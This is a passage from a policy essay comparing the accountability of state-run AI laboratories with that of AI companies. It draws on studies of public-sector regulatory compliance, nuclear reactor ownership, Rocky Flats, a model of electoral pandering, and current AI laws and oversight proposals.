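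Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Congress controls a laboratory when it sets the budget, and holds it to account when it makes the director explain why researchers skipped a test. The two affect each other, because a director who expects that question may decide to run the test.

A state lab and a company answer to different forums. Secrecy weakens nearly all of them.

| Who answers | Forum | What the forum can do | If the research is classified |
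|---|---|---|---|
| State lab | Legislature | Question officials, cut funds, change the law | Works partly, through a few members and cleared staff |
| State lab | Auditors | Examine spending and management | Works partly, with cleared auditors and secret reports |
| State lab | Inspectors general | Investigate from inside the government | Works unless their superiors stop them |
| State lab | Courts | Award damages, block unlawful acts | Often fails, because the government can withhold evidence |
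| State lab | Press | Publicise failures | Depends on leaks |
| State lab | Voters | Remove the governing party | Fails unless another forum informs them |
| Company | Directors | Dismiss managers, stop a release | Works partly, if enough directors have clearances |
| Company | Shareholders | Replace directors, sell shares, sue | Mostly fails |
| Company | Regulators | Inspect, fine, sometimes order a withdrawal | Works only for regulators with clearances |
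| Company | Courts | Award damages, block unlawful acts | Often fails, for the same reason as with a state lab |
| Company | Customers | Take their business elsewhere | Works only for the agency that buys the model |
| Company | Press | Publicise failures | Depends on leaks |

A state lab that worked mainly for security agencies could classify nearly everything it did, whereas a company's secrecy about its classified contracts does not cover the models it sells to everyone else.

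Inspectors general keep the most power in a classified laboratory, because they work inside the government and many have security clearances. But they depend on the president for their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

### Three arguments for the state, and the objections

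A state lab has no owner who would make money from an early launch, so its director could spend six more months testing a model without costing anyone a profit.

Regulators can influence a company because its owners can lose money. A state that owns the laboratory has to regulate itself, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. It can also change the rules when it loses in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, from finishing the Tellico Dam because the dam threatened an endangered fish. Congress exempted the dam from the law the next year.

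Supporters can also argue that elected officials can stop a state lab. Congress ended the Super Collider, and President Nixon ended the biological weapons programme. Nobody outside a company can normally order it to stop lawful work.

However, legislators can only stop what they know about. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Total Information Awareness, a programme to search large collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. After press reports and a public outcry, Congress cut off its funding in September 2003. But Congress let some of the work continue for foreign intelligence in a classified annex, and *National Journal* reported in 2006 that parts of the programme had moved to the NSA. Even members of the responsible committee may learn of a secret programme late. The CIA began its harsh interrogations of terrorism suspects in 2002 but did not brief the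 full Senate Intelligence Committee on them until September 2006.

The third argument is about fairness. A dangerous AI model threatens people who own no shares in the company that made it and never agreed to the risk. If a government takes the risk instead, they can at least vote against it.

Most of the people a state's model could harm cannot vote in that state's elections, though. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, and a disaster caused by an American model might not stop at the border. A majority of voters can also accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority, such as the people who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests. Some of them sued, and in 1984 a judge awarded damages in ten of 24 test cases. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because the law protects the federal government from lawsuits over its policy decisions, including how it had run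 the tests. Congress created a compensation fund in 1990, nearly 40 years after the tests began.

The government can also defeat a lawsuit by keeping evidence secret. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it in 1953. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment.

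Criminal law applies to public bodies even less often. According to Bovens, most European countries give all public bodies immunity from prosecution. Britain, France and the Netherlands allow the prosecution of local authorities but not of the central state, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland allow both. Prosecutors may still be able to charge individual officials, but in a large organisation it is often hard to tell who was responsible, which Bovens calls "the problem of many hands".

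A company can avoid paying full damages by going bankrupt. If its AI model caused damage far greater than its assets, the victims would recover only part of their losses. A state could afford to pay much more, but the law might not require it to.

### Do public bodies obey safety rules?

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested whether American public agencies obey environmental law as well as private firms do. They expected agencies to do worse for two reasons. First, obeying the law costs money. A private firm can often raise its prices to cover this, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to provide the money. Second, agencies face weaker penalties. A regulator that fines a public agency takes money from the public it is trying to protect, and it cannot credibly threaten to close the agency. They give the example of the Environmental Protection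 Agency (EPA), which could hardly shut down the US Navy.

The study covered facilities that do much the same work whoever owns them. For the Clean Air Act, these were 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, studied from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they were 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, studied from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 89% of the utilities. The statistical models controlled for size, past violations, local incomes and other factors.

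| Measure | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of clean air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of clean air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
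| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules in a typical year. Public ownership raised the probability by about one percentage point, a smaller difference than the relative percentages may suggest. The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public bodies comes mainly from the result for fines.

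The monitoring violations are the closest match to AI safety. A utility commits one when it fails to take enough samples, test them properly or report the results. A health violation may come from a polluted river the manager cannot control, but a missing sample is usually the manager's fault. An AI laboratory that skipped or did not report an evaluation would fail in much the same way.

Most of the public facilities belonged to cities and other local bodies, and only 15 of the power plants were federal. Small towns also have trouble paying for new equipment, but a national AI project with billions to spend would not. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still appeared to do worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* that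 motives other than money may make managers respond more strongly to regulators. A scientist who ran a state lab might care a great deal about an official reprimand.

### What happened when reactors changed owners

Nuclear power is a better test case for serious danger. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared they would neglect safety to make more money.

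Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at nuclear reactors after utilities sold them. She used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change at the sold reactors with the change over the same period at reactors that utilities kept. For example, using invented numbers, if emergency shutdowns fell by five a year at the sold reactors and by three at the others, she would attribute a fall of two a year to the sales.

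Hausman (2014) reports fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions at the sold reactors, and less radiation exposure for workers. Other researchers had found that the same sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the safety gains did not come from running the reactors less. She thinks the profit motive helped. A reactor is very profitable once it is built, and an accident can shut it down for months, so an owner in a competitive market has a strong reason to maintain it well.

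The improvement in safety is uncertain, partly because accidents are rare. In an earlier working paper, Hausman (2011) claimed only that safety did not get worse and improved in some cases. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), published in *Energy Economics*, reexamined the data on emergency shutdowns after correcting several methodological problems. The effect became much smaller and was not statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Still, nothing in the evidence suggests that competition made the reactors more dangerous, as critics of the sales had predicted it would.

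The sales are also limited evidence about state ownership, because many of the sellers were private companies with regulated prices. Benson (2019) notes in *Unbundling the Atom* that the unsold reactors belonged to a mix of private and government utilities. Hausman therefore mainly tested whether competition harms safety.

Benson studied reactors in 38 countries and found that market reforms greatly improved reliability in the United States and Canada but did little or nothing elsewhere. Reliability is not the same as safety, but his comparison with France is relevant to plans for a single national AI laboratory. In 1993 researchers credited France's more reliable reactors partly to its national monopoly, which could pass lessons from one site to another. That advantage did not keep France ahead. From 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available 92% of the time and French ones 73%.

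Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might go on earning money from an unsafe reactor. She also warns that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that an owner might neglect repairs at a plant about to close.

AI companies mostly lack such a regulator. A company that skips a test loses revenue only if the model fails visibly or a government intervenes, and the worst failures might come too late for lost revenue or intervention to help. The reactor study therefore supports private ownership under strict regulation more than it supports AI companies as they are. Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that strict regulation would be harder to apply to a state lab.

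### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The government owned the factory and hired private contractors to run it. After a large fire in 1969, scientists from outside the plant tested the soil nearby and found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission then had to admit that some of the plutonium had escaped years earlier.

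The government investigated the plant seriously only in the late 1980s, after a former engineer there talked to the FBI. Agents flew over it at night with infrared cameras, and in June 1989 the FBI and the EPA raided it. Although the plant belonged to another part of the government, they had to trick its managers to get in, telling them that they were coming for a briefing about a terrorist threat.

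In 1992 Rockwell International, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, less than it had received in bonuses for running the plant. Members of the grand jury also wanted to charge individuals, including Department of Energy employees, but prosecutors refused. Nobody went to prison, and the department faced no charges.

In April 1992, the Supreme Court ruled against Ohio, which had tried to fine the Department of Energy over pollution from a uranium plant. The court found that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations. That October, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act in response, which exposed federal sites to the same fines as private ones under the main hazardous waste law and confirmed that the EPA could issue orders against other federal agencies. The act also gave the Department of Energy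 three years before it faced fines for storing certain mixtures of radioactive and chemical waste.

A democratic government held a secret weapons plant to account, then changed the law to make it easier for others to do the same. This supports the state's case, but accountability came about 40 years after the plant opened. If a state lab were training dangerous models, the public could not wait that long.

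An AI laboratory would also be harder to check from outside. Scientists without clearances could test the soil around Rocky Flats, but a skipped safety test leaves no evidence outside the laboratory. An inspector who got inside, though, might have an easier job than the FBI had there, because computers can keep detailed records of every training run. Congress could require the laboratory to preserve those records and store a copy with an outside body.

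### When voters reward the wrong decision

Even a forum with real power can make matters worse if it judges badly. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole modelled this in "The Politician and the Judge" (2004). In their model, an official chooses between two policies and knows which is better. Voters have an opinion too, but they know less than the official and cannot be sure that the official shares their interests. Elections let voters remove a bad official, but they also tempt a good one to choose the popular policy even when it is wrong, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering.

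Suppose a minister must decide whether to launch a new model. Tests show that delay is the right choice, but a launch would be popular. If voters do not find out before the election which choice was right, the minister has a 0.8 chance of re-election after launching and a 0.3 chance after delaying. If they do find out, the minister is certain to be re-elected after delaying and certain to lose after launching.

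Let *q* be the chance that voters find out in time. The minister's chances of re-election are:

After delaying: q + 0.3(1 − q)

After launching: 0.8(1 − q)

A minister who cares only about staying in office delays if the first is larger, which happens when *q* is more than 1/3.

| Chance that voters find out before the election | Re-election chance after delaying | Re-election chance after launching |
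|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The threshold is lower if the minister cares about doing the right thing. If the minister values that as much as an extra 0.2 chance of re-election, *q* only has to be more than 0.2.

Long-term dangers keep *q* low because the harm may appear years after the vote. Classification can lower *q* further, although complete secrecy would also remove the temptation to pander, since voters cannot reward a launch they never hear about. Partial secrecy, in which the government announces every launch but classifies the test results, would be the worst arrangement for safety, and governments that want both prestige and security have good reason to choose it.

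The example also assumes that voters want a launch. If they preferred tighter limits on AI, a minister might hold back a safe and useful model. That would be a smaller mistake than launching a dangerous one, but it could delay research that needs the model.

Maskin and Tirole concluded that societies should often leave a decision to someone who does not face re-election, such as a judge, when the public knows little about the subject and the results take a long time to appear. Both conditions apply to testing frontier models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is similar in that its trustees are supposed to gain nothing from the company's profits. But voters cannot easily remove a judge with bad aims, so the argument is weaker when people distrust whoever makes the appointments.

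### What the law requires of companies

By 2026 AI companies had several legal duties, many of which would not apply to a state lab. Supporters of a state lab sometimes overlook these duties and write as if companies answered only to their shareholders.

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so American stock market rules require it to publish audited accounts and report certain important events soon after they happen. A listed company normally has four business days to disclose a cyber-attack after deciding that it matters to investors, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. The public has already learned a good deal about Anthropic's computing contracts because of these rules, whereas the American government publishes only totals for its spending on intelligence. But the rules exist to protect investors, so a company may not have to disclose a danger to the public that investors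 would consider unimportant.

A California law in force since January 2026 deals more directly with safety. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain to what extent they used outside evaluators. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

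California's AI safety law does not require companies to hire safety auditors. The state's privacy rules do require yearly cybersecurity audits of large businesses that handle a lot of personal data, but the first reports are not due until 2028. The safety law's maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

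The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It has had these powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how strictly it will use them.

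The EU's AI Act is more lenient toward governments than toward companies. It does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined. EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million for using a banned type of AI, compared with up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for a company.

A US federal lab would also escape California's law, because a state cannot regulate the federal government without permission from Congress. California's attorney general could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but he would probably have had no case if a federal lab had carried it out. A federal lab would answer mainly to its owner, the federal government, while a California company that sells in Europe has to deal with California, Washington and Brussels, which do not all want the same thing.

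Under the law as of late 2026, a state lab would be less accountable to the public than its supporters suggest, and for classified work it could be less accountable than a company. A legislature that set up a state lab could partly change this by writing different rules for it, as Congress did for hazardous waste in 1992.

### Designing an accountable state lab

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what those rules might be. She imagines that the American government has brought artificial general intelligence development into one project under its control. She takes no position on whether it should, but proposes seven safety features for such a project.

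| Feature | How it would work | Effect on accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report at set times, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows certain abilities | Gives a forum the facts it needs, if the reports reach one |
| Pause protocols | Staff or leaders can stop work, and each new stage needs a written case that it is safe | Makes the builders prove safety |
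| Board oversight | Technical experts approve or block training runs, using powers from Congress | Creates a body that can impose consequences |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors check how managers handle risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Produces useful evidence, but both groups work for the project |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and plan for crises such as stolen weights | Could correct exaggerated claims about a rival's progress |
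| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries obey an AI agreement | Could let other governments act as a forum |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in research | Keeps people responsible for work that AI carries out |

The plan for sharing information is the most detailed. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time a model's effective computing power (which also counts improvements in method) doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. She wants reports after similar increases in computing power as well as every few months, and she would set the threshold for reporting an ability well below the threshold for stopping work. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House, which cut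 the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year.

Researchers could also raise safety concerns through a dissent channel. They could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case, and the project would have to resolve the complaint rather than just record it. This would have helped the scientists who doubted the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor safety research. It would help less if the government's leaders already knew about a danger and had decided to accept it.

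Most of these features help the project's leaders find out what is happening, which is valuable but doesn't make them answer to anyone else. Reports of dangerous abilities would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk team. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the board as part of the project's leadership. A legislature that wanted to hold the project to account would need to receive the reports too, at least through a committee with its own technical staff.

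The board is the most important feature because it could refuse a training run. Its independence would depend on who could dismiss its members. Congress had tried to protect the independence of two federal officials, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep them out of their posts while they challenged their dismissals. One had served on the board that hears complaints from federal whistleblowers.

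Hastings-Woodhouse says the president might be able to create the project under the Defense Production Act, but the board would need a new law from Congress. A president in a hurry could therefore start training before the board existed. Congress could prevent this by refusing to fund any large training run until the board was in place.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body that Congress created in 1988 for nuclear weapons plants, could serve as a model. Its experts can inspect secret sites and publish recommendations. The energy secretary must accept or reject each one and give public reasons for any rejection. This fits Bovens's definition well, because the secretary must explain a decision to a forum that understands the subject. But the board cannot fine anyone or close a plant on its own authority. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order restricting the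 board's access to people and information, and Congress had to step in to protect that access.

An AI board would need stronger powers. Konisky and Teodoro's study suggests that fines would achieve little, since a state lab would pay them with public money. Withholding something the lab's leaders want, such as permission for the next training run, would be more effective. The board could also publish its decisions and the main test results within a few months, leaving out details that would help an attacker. In terms of Maskin and Tirole's model, this would raise the chance that voters learn the truth before they vote.

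Other governments could provide a further check. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in partnership with companies. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by large technology companies or by one state. The partnership would begin with a pilot, and the partners would invest more only as they learned from it. An ally that had helped fund the project could demand to see the test results, and an American election would not remove this check.

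But the allies might be reluctant to use that power if they depended on the United States for defence or chips. They would also still be trying to stay ahead of countries outside the partnership. Belfield expects that such institutions could take years or decades to build, and the companies are unlikely to wait.

He also proposes rules that would not require a state lab. Companies would give regulators a safety case before each frontier training run, let auditors check how they used their largest data centres, and eventually need permission to release high-risk models. Regulators could enforce this by controlling who may buy large numbers of advanced chips. A legislature that could create a strong, independent board for a state lab could instead give that board these powers over companies. The board would then judge labs that the government did not own, and it could fine them.
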